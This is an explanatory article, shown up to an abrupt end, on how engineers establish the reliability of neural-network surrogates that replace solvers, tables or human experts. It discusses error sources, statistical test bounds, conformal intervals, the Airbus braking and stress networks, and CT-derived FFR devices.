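# Machine learning components that replace solvers or experts: how to establish that they are correct and reliable

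## What these components replace and how they can fail

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Engineers increasingly use such components, usually neural networks, to replace something they already trust but find too slow, too large or too expensive to use everywhere. The network gives roughly the same answers but is much faster, smaller or cheaper. Whether its answers are close enough for an aircraft or a medical device depends on what the network replaced and what happens when it is wrong.

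A network's reference is whatever it imitates. The reference can be a solver, a program that computes an answer from stated equations or an optimization problem, usually slowly. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues at Airbus, 2024) studies prototype networks that calculate 81 stresses from 216 loads on an aircraft structure, replacing a simulation that is too slow for routine use across a fleet. The reference can also be a stored table of precomputed answers. For example, researchers have compressed the very large table behind ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, into networks. A third kind of reference is a bigger network. Hugging Face trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to reproduce the outputs of Google's larger BERT. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the larger model the teacher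 and the smaller one the student.

The last kind of reference is a person, such as an inspector who looks for bad welds in car bodies at a factory. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aerospace, rail and car companies, describes a camera and a trained network as a promising substitute, provided someone can guarantee that they perform at least as well as the inspector.

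A learned component that reproduces a reference's answers using fewer resources is a surrogate. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, use the word more broadly for any function S, even a polynomial, that satisfies x(μ) ≈ S(μ), where μ is the inputs and x is the true output. The builder has to choose what "≈" means, as they point out, and much of the trouble with surrogates starts with that choice.

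### What a wrong answer does

Whether a network's errors are harmless or dangerous can depend on what it is used for. An engineer who uses a surrogate to sort through ten thousand wing shapes will normally run the real solver on the few that look best. A wrong prediction then wastes some computing time or causes the engineer to miss a good design. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026), which is mostly critical of the field, lists steady aerodynamics and design exploration among the areas where surrogates are already useful. Even in these areas, an optimizer that searches for the best predicted design tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

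Advising a person is a more serious use. The Airbus networks are meant to help plan maintenance for each aircraft from its own flight history, instead of assuming the worst for the whole fleet. If a network underestimates a stress, a part may stay in service too long. A maintenance engineer checks the estimate before making a decision, but can catch an error only if the number is absurd, because a plausible wrong number looks like a correct one.

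In a control loop, no person checks the component's output before the system acts on it. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* considers a network that replaces a braking-distance model too slow to run on board. An underestimate may make the vehicle brake too late, while an overestimate makes it brake early. The paper therefore defines the surrogate as safe if it overestimates the reference with high probability. Its method shifts the network's outputs upward until they meet this requirement, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

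The least risky use is to assist a solver that still computes the final answer. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) mentions networks that supply the initial guess for an iterative solver. Such a solver repeatedly improves its guess until the equations hold to within a set tolerance, so a bad initial guess usually adds iterations without changing the result. If the problem has several solutions, though, the solver may settle on a different one. If the network instead replaces a step outright and its output goes straight into the next step, its errors stay in the simulation, and the case is closer to a control loop than to an initial guess.

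### Why this is not image recognition

A network that replaces a solver avoids two problems found in image recognition, the source of many familiar worries about neural networks. In image recognition, people label the training pictures, so more labels require more people, and nobody can specify in terms of pixels what makes something a picture of a pedestrian.

Engineers can run a solver on inputs they choose and generate as many correct answers as their computing time allows. Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, ran a heat-conduction solver on 2,000 random heat sources for each of two data sets, and kept 1,500 of each for testing. According to *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026), these solver runs are often the largest part of the one-time computation needed to build a surrogate.

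The problem also often comes with a specification, a written, checkable statement of what a correct output is. In the heat problem, the temperature T must satisfy −k∇²T = S, where k is the conductivity and S the heat source, and T must take a fixed value on the boundary. We can put the network's temperature field into that equation and compute the residual, S + k∇²T, which is zero everywhere for an exact solution. Computing the residual doesn't require running the solver. Specifications can also be looser. For the stress networks, Ducoffe and colleagues wrote a stability rule with the help of structural engineers. If every load shifts by at most 5%, no stress may shift by more than 5%, or by more than 1 unit where the stress is 10 or below.

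A stored table may be even easier to check against, since a program can go through it entry by entry. A large teacher model can answer as many queries as needed, but it offers no specification, and the student copies its mistakes. Human inspectors have limited time, may disagree with each other, and can't specify in pixels what a bad weld looks like. The weld network therefore has more in common with ordinary image recognition than with the stress network, and methods that suit one of these networks may be useless for the other.

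### What a trained network computes

A network of this kind is a long but simple formula. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −3, the inputs 4 and 2 give 8 − 2 − 3 = 3, and the neuron outputs 3. The inputs 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, and the neuron outputs 0.

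The Airbus networks stack two layers of 165 such neurons and a final layer of plain weighted sums:

f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of 216 loads, the W's are tables of weights and the b's are lists of biases. The weights and biases total 76,641 adjustable numbers. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive, the whole formula is a straight-line function of the loads; when one switches, the slope changes. A ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces, which makes mathematical proofs about it possible, but the number of pieces makes those proofs hard. With 330 neurons there are up to 2³³⁰ on-off patterns, a number of 100 digits, though many of those patterns can never occur.

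The formula contains nothing about metal or the balance of forces. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey written for avionics, describes learning as data-driven design, in which the data determine the algorithm's behaviour through training. An engineer cannot tell whether the stresses are right by reading the 76,641 numbers.

Training sets those numbers. The usual procedure starts from random values and adjusts them, a little at a time, to reduce a loss such as the mean squared error over N examples:

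L = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ is the reference's answer for input xᵢ. The reason for using an average is mostly practical. Every example contributes its own small correction, and a random batch of examples gives a fair estimate of the correction that the full set would call for. The largest error has no such convenience. It depends on a single example, a different one from step to step, and finding it means going through all of them. In any case the largest error over the examples is not the largest error over all possible inputs, which nobody can read off a sample.

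Delseny and colleagues give three reasons why training can fall short. Even the best network of the chosen size and shape may fit the reference poorly (approximation error). The training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs (estimation error). The step-by-step adjustment of the weights may stop at a mediocre set when a better one exists (optimization error). A bigger network helps with approximation error, and more solver runs help with estimation error. Training again from a different random start gives some idea of the optimization error.

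### Three errors that add up

Suppose training went well and the surrogate agrees closely with its solver. The answer can still be far from the truth. Write û for the surrogate's answer, u_s for the solver's, u_e for the exact solution of the equations, and u_w for what a perfect measurement in the world would find. Then

‖û − u_w‖ ≤ ‖û − u_s‖ + ‖u_s − u_e‖ + ‖u_e − u_w‖

The triangle inequality bounds a surrogate's total error by the sum of three errors: the surrogate's error relative to the solver, the solver's error relative to the exact solution of its equations, and the equations' error relative to the real system. These errors may partly cancel in practice, but nobody can count on that, so a guarantee on the total needs a bound on each.

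Engineers measure a surrogate's error relative to the solver by running both on the same inputs. The solver has its own error because it divides space and time into a finite mesh, and engineers estimate this error by refining the mesh. *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* (2020), for instance, fits a simple formula to the answers from several mesh spacings, extrapolates to a spacing of zero, and accounts for the surrogate's error separately. Engineers need an experiment to measure the third error, the difference between the solver's equations and reality.

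The second term can be the larger one. Wade and Teferra report that halving the mesh spacing changed their solver's temperatures by an average of 0.16%. On the milder of their two data sets, their best network differed from the solver on the coarser mesh by an average of about 0.03% over the test cases. These are not quite the same kind of average, but the network was evidently closer to the solver than the solver was to its own result on the finer mesh. Training the network further would have barely reduced its total error. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* also warns that its errors against the true solution may exceed the errors it reports.

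Most guarantees for learned components cover only the first term, the difference between the network's answer and the solver's. A method that tests an answer against the equations can cover this term together with the second, the solver's error in solving those equations. No calculation can cover the third, because it concerns whether the equations describe the actual wing. When the network replaces a human expert, there is no middle term, and the remaining two are how far the network departs from the expert and how often the expert is wrong.

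### Why a low average error is not enough

If a surrogate is 20% wrong on one input in 10,000, those failures add 0.002 percentage points to its mean error, too little to notice in a table of results. If it runs 1,000 times a day, it gives a bad answer about every ten days. Squaring the errors, as training usually does, makes these failures only slightly easier to detect. If all the other answers are 1% off, the failures raise the root-mean-square error from 1% to 1.02%.

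Real failures are also concentrated in certain cases. Wade and Teferra built their heat problem so that a few sources produce far hotter fields than the rest; in the harsher data set, the median peak temperature is 712 K and the highest is 1,109 K. They trained one network on solver outputs and another on the residual of the heat equation, each with 400 training cases, and recorded the largest error in each of 1,500 test fields. The network trained on solver outputs had the lower average of these errors, 1.70% compared with 1.89%, but its worst error was about twice as large, at 60 K compared with 29 K (about 15% and 7% of the full temperature range).

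The large errors occurred mostly on the hottest fields, which were hotter than any in the training data. In one test from the milder set, the true peak was 17 K above the hottest training example, but the network predicted a peak only 5.7 K above it. These errors matter because engineers are often looking for the hottest case.

A low average error can also hide errors within a single answer. Networks fit broad, smooth features first and fine detail much later. Duraisamy trained a small network on a sum of four sine waves of equal height, and the finest wave, with 15 times the frequency of the coarsest, took 158 times as many training steps to fit. Fine detail adds little to the mean squared error, but it controls gradients, and therefore stresses and heat fluxes. The problem gets worse when the input leaves out detail that affects the output, because several outputs are then consistent with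 the same input. The single prediction with the smallest mean squared error is their average, a smoothed field that may match none of them. More training does not fix this, because the smoothed field is the training optimum.

Small errors can also accumulate over time. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) used neural networks to replace one inner step of a simulation of a collapsing star, so each output fed into the next time step. Accuracy on stored data was a poor guide to how long the simulation ran before crashing. The two had a correlation of 0.73 across fourteen networks, but this fell to −0.04 after accounting for differences between families of networks. One run, which had a safeguard that sent doubtful cases back to the exact solver, never crashed, but its density drifted steadily by about 0.003 percentage points per step and was 19.9%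 too low after 6,000 steps. This result comes from one code and one kind of star, and strong damping in another system might well keep such a bias from accumulating, but a test of single steps would not show whether it does.

The Airbus networks are a more ambiguous example. Ducoffe and colleagues checked the 5% stability rule around 1,000 test points and found that a network trained for 2 passes over the data broke it at 442 of them, and one trained for 500 passes broke it at 448. Longer training normally improves average accuracy, but here it did not improve stability. Some of these violations may come from the rule rather than the networks. Where two large loads nearly cancel, shifting them by 5% in opposite directions changes the true stress by much more than 5%, so an exact solver would also break the rule. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits need to be investigated.

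### Four words that are easy to confuse

Jakeman and colleagues describe verification in scientific computing as checking whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation as checking whether those equations are the right ones for the purpose. Validation therefore means comparing a model's answers with measurements or trusted results for a stated use. In machine learning, by contrast, a "validation set" is a batch of examples held back for tuning. Network verification is a narrower and stronger check, a mathematical proof that a trained network meets a specification for every input in a stated region. A network verification method is sound if the guarantees it claims are never false, though it may still be unable to determine whether a network meets the specification.

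A certificate is data supplied with an answer that a separate program can use to confirm the answer or bound its error. For example, a program that proposes a low-cost schedule for power plants can also supply a proven lower limit on the cost of any schedule. The difference between the proposed schedule's cost and that limit is the most that a better schedule could save. Certification is the approval of a product by an authority, such as an aviation regulator, and an aircraft can obtain it without any certificates of this kind. Delseny and colleagues use "certification" more broadly, to include cases with no outside authority.

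### Five positions

Engineers and regulators disagree about which kind of evidence should count most. Those who favour testing would trust a surrogate on the same basis as other engineering models, by comparing it with its solver and with measurements under the conditions of its intended use. Jakeman and colleagues adapt the established procedures to learned models. Those who favour proof object that tests only sample the inputs, and want network verification to cover every input in a stated region before anyone uses the component. Others would leave the network unproven and check each answer as it is produced. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) does this with an error estimate computed from the residual and supported by a theorem under stated conditions. System designers expect the network to fail occasionally, so they add a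 fallback, such as a trusted solver, table or backup controller, that takes over when the network's answer is rejected. In the development-assurance view, which comes from aviation, confidence depends on a disciplined and documented process whose rigor increases with the harm a failure could do. However, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) acknowledges that the usual tracing of each line of code to a requirement is hard to apply to a trained network.

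## The case for testing: validation against the solver and statistical bounds

A fluid solver's answer never matches the air around a real wing exactly, and nobody can prove how close it comes. Engineers already trust such solvers because they have compared them with experiments and recorded the conditions in which they agreed well enough. Those who favour testing want to validate surrogates, the networks trained to imitate solvers, in the same way. Testing treats the network as a black box, so it works for a network of any size or design. Comparing the network's output with measurements also covers the error in the solver's equations.

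### Documented tests for a stated use

Jakeman and colleagues set out this view in 16 recommendations. Before training a network, the builder follows the first four by writing down what the model is for, which outputs matter, the conditions in which people will use it, and why this type of model suits the job. These choices determine what counts as a good test. If an optimizer will use the surrogate to improve a wing, the test should measure how far the resulting design is from the true best one. If the surrogate will estimate risk, the test should check whether it reproduces the mean and variance of the solver's answers across many conditions. A network that does well on one of these tests could do badly on the other.

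The running example is a network that predicts how fast the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland flows, given the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it. Modellers train the network on solver runs, then adjust the friction until the predicted surface speeds match measured ones. Next they compare the network's predictions with data they have not yet used, such as how the grounding line, where the ice leaves the bed and begins to float, moved over the last decade. They ultimately want to predict how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100, but there is no data on that to compare with the prediction.

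Engineers build simulations largely to predict what they can't measure, so Jakeman and colleagues don't treat a good match with past data as final acceptance. They want the builder to estimate every source of error, including randomness in the training run, work out their combined effect on the final prediction, and compare that with a limit agreed with the people who will rely on the prediction. For sea level in 2100, the limit might be 1% of the predicted mean, while an aircraft designer may need a much stricter one. They admit that error from the form of the model itself is hard to estimate, especially for a model with no physics in it.

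Some established checks don't transfer well to networks. To check a heat solver, an engineer can pick an answer, say T = sin(πx), and put it into the equation −kT″ = S to find the heat source that would produce it, S = kπ² sin(πx). The solver should then recover T from S. For many solvers, theory also predicts that halving the mesh spacing will divide the error by four, so if the error only halves, there is probably a bug. Most networks have no known rate at which the error should shrink. Doubling the training data may barely reduce the error because training has stalled at a mediocre set of weights, and the engineer can't easily tell this apart from a bug.

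As a partial substitute, Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining the network on different samples of data and from different random starts, and reporting how much the error varies. They also suggest generating artificial data from a network with random weights and training a second network of the same kind on it. Some setting of the second network's weights fits this data exactly, so a large remaining error suggests a problem in the training procedure or the code. They consider it insufficient to test one trained network on one held-out set, as is usual, because this doesn't show how the error depends on the amount of data or the size of the network.

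The remaining recommendations are mostly about record-keeping, and some of these records matter for safety. For example, if a solver crashes on certain inputs, the builder may delete those runs. The surrogate then has no training examples in what may be the hardest part of its range, and a test set with the same gap won't reveal the problem.

The nuclear industry is taking a similar approach. In *Towards the reliable use of metamodels in critical systems*, Bousquet and Iooss (2026), of the French power company EDF, start from the validation process that nuclear safety studies already use for computer codes. They propose judging a surrogate on conformity, robustness, explainability and transparency, each with its own methods and criteria.

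### A surrogate tested on patients

Cardiologists decide whether to treat a narrowed coronary artery partly from its fractional flow reserve (FFR), the blood pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, at maximum flow. A value of 0.80 or less suggests that too little blood is getting through. Measuring FFR requires threading a catheter into the artery. A flow solver can estimate it from a CT scan, but this takes a lot of computation, so Siemens Healthineers trained a network to replace the solver. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of coronary computed tomography angiography-derived fractional flow reserve (CT-FFR)*, the company generated 12,000 artificial artery trees, ran a simplified flow solver on each, trained the network on 10,000 of them and checked it on the other 2,000.

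The developers reported in 2016 that, on scans from 87 patients, the network took 2.4 seconds where the solver took 196, and its values had a correlation of 0.9994 with the solver's. Against catheter measurements of 125 narrowings in the same patients, the network's correlation was 0.729. It detected 31 of the 38 narrowings with a measured FFR of 0.80 or less and correctly classified 73 of the other 87 as above that threshold, so it was wrong about roughly one narrowing in six. Almost all of that error came from the solver, its equations and the scans it started from, so a better network would have reduced it very little.

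Larger studies had similar results. One study, at five centres in Europe, Asia and the United States, compared the network, the solver and the catheter on 525 vessels in 351 patients. The network's results had a correlation of 0.997 with the solver's. Both scored 0.84 on a standard measure of diagnostic performance, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while reading the scan by eye scored 0.69.

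In practice, the faster computation shortened the whole process only slightly. Tesche, De Cecco and colleagues also compared the two methods and found that the process took 40.5 minutes with the network and 43.4 with the solver. The difference is close to the three minutes the developers had saved. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent extracting the arteries from the scan, and a radiologist may have to correct the result by hand. The Siemens version used in *Incremental diagnostic value of coronary computed tomography angiography derived fractional flow reserve* was still not commercially available.

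Keya Medical's DeepVessel FFR, a different network, did reach the market. The company trained it on solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, according to *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology*. In April 2022 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, found it substantially equivalent to products already on sale, and Hall (2023), in *Could an Emerging Deep Learning Modality Enhance CCTA Assessment*, reported its launch the following January. It had to match HeartFlow's product, which solves the flow equations and is still the best-validated of its kind, according to *Emerging quantitative CCTA imaging biomarkers for cardiovascular risk stratification*.

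The summary of the FDA submission, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a trial on 311 vessels in 244 patients at eight sites in Europe and the United States. Keya had to show, with 95% confidence intervals, that the network's sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 70%. The network detected 86.9% of the vessels with low flow (interval 80.6% to 92.7%) and cleared 86.7% of the others (82.0% to 91.1%). The trial compared the network with the catheter, so its results include the network's error, the solver's error and the error in the equations. When catheter measurements exist, comparison with them is much better evidence than agreement with a solver.

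The US rule for such software, eCFR's *Coronary vascular physiologic simulation software device*, dates from 2015 and applies the same requirements to a solver and a network. The maker must compare the output with a clinically accepted method, use data that represent the intended patients and scanners, and estimate the probability of an incorrect result. The maker can't count several vessels from one patient as independent tests without justification, and must set any cutoff before the validation begins. Simulation engineers ask for nearly the same things. However, the rule covers software whose results a qualified clinician reviews, where a device that is wrong on 13% of vessels can still be useful, though it would be useless in a control loop.

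### Faster than which solver?

People usually accept a surrogate's extra error because the surrogate is fast, so a test must also measure its speed fairly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found that most published speed comparisons between learned and standard solvers for fluid-related equations are unfair. They looked for every paper up to April 2023 that made such a comparison, searching the publication lists of 258 researchers and the papers citing two well-known works. Of the 358 candidates, 82 met their criteria, and 76 of those claimed that the learned solver beat the standard one.

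McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of these 76 papers compared the network with the standard solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether that solver was efficient for the equation. The first rule matters because a solver can also trade accuracy for speed. In a two-dimensional flow simulation, doubling the mesh spacing leaves a quarter as many cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so the solver runs about eight times faster. If a paper compares a less accurate network with a solver on a very fine mesh, much of the reported speed-up may come from the difference in accuracy.

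McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and the 14 fair ones tended to report smaller gains. They then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with better standard solvers, and the standard solver did better in seven of them. The most cited paper of the group, by Li and colleagues, had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which shrank to 7 times. Lu and colleagues had reported that their network was 24 times faster than the solver, but it was 10 times slower than a better one.

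These ratings depend on the judgement of two specialists, although they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. Their review leaves out solid mechanics, weather models and most problems in which engineers infer causes from measurements. It also provides little evidence about whether the networks' answers were accurate. The review still matters for reliability because methods for estimating a trusted solver's error already exist. If a coarse run of that solver is as fast and as accurate as the network, an engineer should therefore normally prefer the solver.

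McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results, of which 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. An engineer therefore can't learn how well surrogates generally perform by averaging the published tests. The case for testing depends on tests planned for a particular component, with the pass mark set in advance, as in the Keya trial.

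### How many passed tests are enough?

Suppose an engineer has defined a failure, for example an error above 5%, and the surrogate passes every one of n tests. What does this establish about its failure rate? If the surrogate fails on a random input with probability ε or more, it passes a single test with probability at most 1 − ε, and it passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the chance of such a lucky run below δ, the engineer needs (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

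n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, the denominator is almost exactly ε. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the engineer needs roughly 3/ε tests without a failure.

Showing that a surrogate fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, with δ at one in a million, takes about 13,800 passed tests. If the solver needs one minute to produce each correct answer, this takes about ten days of computing, or a few hours on a hundred processors. Raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the number of tests by less than five, but dividing the failure-rate bound ε by ten multiplies it by ten.

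The formula is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs. It holds only if the engineer draws the test inputs independently and at random from the distribution the claim is about, and nobody changes the network after seeing the results. If the surrogate fails the 9,000th test and its builder retrains it, the count goes back to zero. An engineer who expects an occasional failure can allow for it, but has to decide this before testing starts. In the example, allowing one failure raises the number of tests from about 13,800 to about 16,700.

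δ is the chance that a surrogate with a failure rate of ε or more would pass all the tests. It is often misread as the chance that this particular surrogate is bad, which also depends on how often builders produce bad surrogates.

### The limit for extreme reliability

Safety-critical systems often need failure rates far below one in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate ε is below one in a billion, the formula requires about 3 billion passed tests. If the solver takes one minute per test, running them would take about 5,700 years. A thousand processors would still need almost six years, and nobody could change the network during that time.

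Butler and Finelli analyzed this problem for ordinary software at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

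They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but just finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years. Engineers who retrain a surrogate after each failure would have the same problem, and less reason to trust the trend, because retraining can change the network's answers on any input.

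Butler and Finelli identified one exception relevant to surrogates. Testing time depends on how often the system receives an input in service and on how long one test takes. A system that receives few inputs has few chances to fail, so it can have a higher failure rate per input and needs fewer tests. If each test is also quick, the total testing time becomes manageable. The middle column of the table gives their figures for tests of 0.1 seconds. The last column repeats the calculation for a surrogate that needs one minute of solver time per test.

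| Inputs in service | Expected testing time, 0.1 s per test | Expected testing time, 1 min per test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years | 680 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years | 1.1 million years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years | 19,000 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years | 790 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days | 26 years |

Even for a surrogate that runs only once a day, producing the correct answers needed for testing would thus take too long. Engineers can sometimes test without the solver. If the specification requires the residual of an equation to stay below a limit, each check may take a millisecond, and 3 billion checks then take 35 days. But a small residual doesn't always prove that the error is small.

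A claimed failure rate of one in a billion would be hard to support even with unlimited testing. The test inputs have to include every kind of situation about as often as it arises in service, down to situations that arise once in a billion uses. No operator has records of situations that rare, so an engineer can only assume their frequency, and the claim is no more reliable than that assumption.

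Standards bodies have not fully resolved how much reliability statistical testing can demonstrate. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of it highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are relatively modest. Testing can't provide the whole case for a surrogate whose failure could bring down an aircraft, but it can provide much of the case for one that has to fail less than once in 10,000 uses because something else catches its failures.

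### Raising the output until it is safe

In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Airbus researchers applied this kind of statistics to the network that predicts an aircraft's braking distance. They counted only underestimates as failures, because an underestimate could send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

A network trained in the usual way does badly by this standard. In *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), such a network, trained on 544,000 examples, had a mean squared error of only 5.3 but underestimated the distance in 55% of cases. This is to be expected, because squared error penalizes an underestimate no more than an overestimate of the same size.

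To decide how far to shift the outputs upward, the engineers take a fresh calibration set, which played no part in training, and find the case where the network's answer is furthest below the reference. They then add that amount to every future answer. If the worst underestimate in the set is 12 metres, a prediction of 1,190 metres becomes 1,202. In symbols, with f for the reference and S for the surrogate,

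t* = max (f(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ)) over the calibration set

and the aircraft uses S(x) + t*.

The shifted network overestimates every calibration case by construction, so those cases can't serve as an independent test. Ducoffe and the other Airbus researchers therefore proved a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. It builds on Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an observed proportion is likely to be from the true probability. With 181,000 calibration cases and δ at one in a billion, they could guarantee that the network underestimates at most 4 cases in 10,000. On a separate test set, the estimated rate of underestimates was at most 1 in 100,000.

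A shorter argument gives a tighter bound for the shift t*. If a random case has probability ε of reaching or exceeding a given level of underestimation, then t* is below that level only if all n calibration cases were below it. This has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same expression as for n passed tests. With 181,000 cases and δ at one in a billion, ε is about 1.1 in 10,000. The Airbus bound is looser because it also covers smaller shifts that leave some underestimates in place.

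The shift raised the mean squared error from about 5 to between 94 and 142, depending on how the engineers trained the network. They got the lowest error, 94, by adding an estimate of the eventual shift to the training loss, so that training also reduced the worst underestimate. A single bad calibration case still makes every answer longer, even in conditions where the network was accurate.

The guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the distribution that the engineers chose for calibration, and this choice can matter more than the 4 in 10,000. Ducoffe notes that the distribution can come from real data or be uniform over a chosen domain, and that certification authorities want the domain to be wider than actual operations. Widening the domain can weaken the guarantee for actual operations. Suppose actual landings are spread evenly over 1% of a uniform domain. A failure rate of 4 in 10,000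 over the whole domain would then allow a failure rate of 4% among actual landings, if all the failures were in that 1%. A guarantee for every point of the domain would avoid this, and Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, train networks to provide one.

### Conformal intervals

Most surrogates don't have a safe direction, and their users would rather have an error interval around each answer. Split conformal prediction produces one from held-out examples. For a surrogate with a single output and a chosen miss rate α, it works as follows:

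1. Train the surrogate S on one set of examples and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the reference on n new inputs and record the size of each error, sᵢ = |f(xᵢ) − S(xᵢ)|.
3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest as q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For each new input x, report the interval from S(x) − q to S(x) + q.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the interval contains the reference's answer with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the new case's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 950, so the new error is among the 950 smallest of 1,000 with a probability of 95%. The argument makes no assumptions about the network or the equations, so even an inaccurate surrogate gets valid intervals, though they are very wide.

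The Airbus shift is closely related. Setting the shift to the largest of n errors, counting only underestimates, gives an average failure rate of at most 1/(n + 1). For 181,000 cases that is about 5.5 in a million, which is consistent with the rate on the test set. The guarantee of 4 in 10,000 is much weaker because it allows for an unlucky calibration set.

The conformal guarantee, by contrast, is an average over both possible calibration sets and inputs. The intervals from any one calibration set may therefore cover somewhat more or less than 95% of new cases. With 999 calibration cases, the true coverage will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%. Averaging over inputs is the more serious limitation, because intervals with 95% coverage overall could cover all the easy cases and none of the hardest 5%.

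The heat networks of Wade and Teferra show how this could happen. If an engineer calibrated at 95% using the largest error in each of their 1,500 test fields, q would be the 1,426th smallest of these errors, and 74 fields would have larger ones. Many of the 74 would probably be among the hottest fields, so the bound would be least reliable for an engineer looking for the highest temperature, even though the 95% coverage was correct across all fields.

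One partial remedy is to divide each calibration error by an estimate of the case's difficulty, such as the disagreement among networks trained from different random starts, and then multiply the interval for each new case by that case's estimate. Difficult cases then get wider intervals, but the guarantee is still an average. Another is to calibrate separately for groups of inputs, such as strong and weak heat sources. Each group then has its own 95% guarantee, but it needs its own solver runs, and its coverage is still an average within the group. Data alone can't establish the coverage at one exact input, because the calibration set almost never contains that input.

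All of this assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, so an interval calibrated within the training range can fail outside it. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) points out the same assumption in a related family of methods.

When a surrogate predicts a whole temperature field, intervals that cover the temperature at each point 95% of the time may almost never cover all the points at once. The simplest correction divides the allowed miss rate by the number of predictions. For 10,000 points, this allows a miss rate of 5 in a million at each point, and the method then needs at least 199,999 calibration runs to give a finite interval. The same problem arises in predicting how a system evolves, where every variable needs a bound at every time step. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under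 Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) studies this problem for systems known only through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular system.

A method that needs fewer runs is to treat the largest error anywhere in a field as the error of that run. Each calibration run then supplies one number, and the resulting band covers the entire field in at least 95% of cases. Nineteen runs are enough, but with so few, q is the largest error among them. The band is also equally wide everywhere, so one badly predicted corner makes it too wide for the rest of the field unless the engineer first scales the errors by location.

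## The case for proof: verifying the network before it is used

Once training ends, a network's weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed formula that an engineer can analyze. A test evaluates this formula at one input, while a proof covers every input in a region. For example, a proof can show that no combination of loads within stated limits makes the predicted stress exceed 300. A proof therefore doesn't require the billions of tests that an extreme reliability claim would otherwise take, or a guess about how often each input will occur.

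Engineers who favour proof accept that it works best for small networks, and only for properties that can be stated precisely. Surrogates are often small (the Airbus stress networks have only 330 hidden neurons), and the solver or table they replace usually supplies a precise specification.

### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

When another aircraft comes near a drone, the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu advises a weak or strong turn left or right, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. Its designers described each encounter by seven quantities, including the distance, both speeds and the previous advisory, and calculated a score for each of the five advisories in 120 million situations. The resulting table has 600 million numbers and takes more than 2 GB, even after the designers reduced it to 1/180 of its original size. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft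 Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that a version below 120 MB would fit on older avionics computers, and that certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

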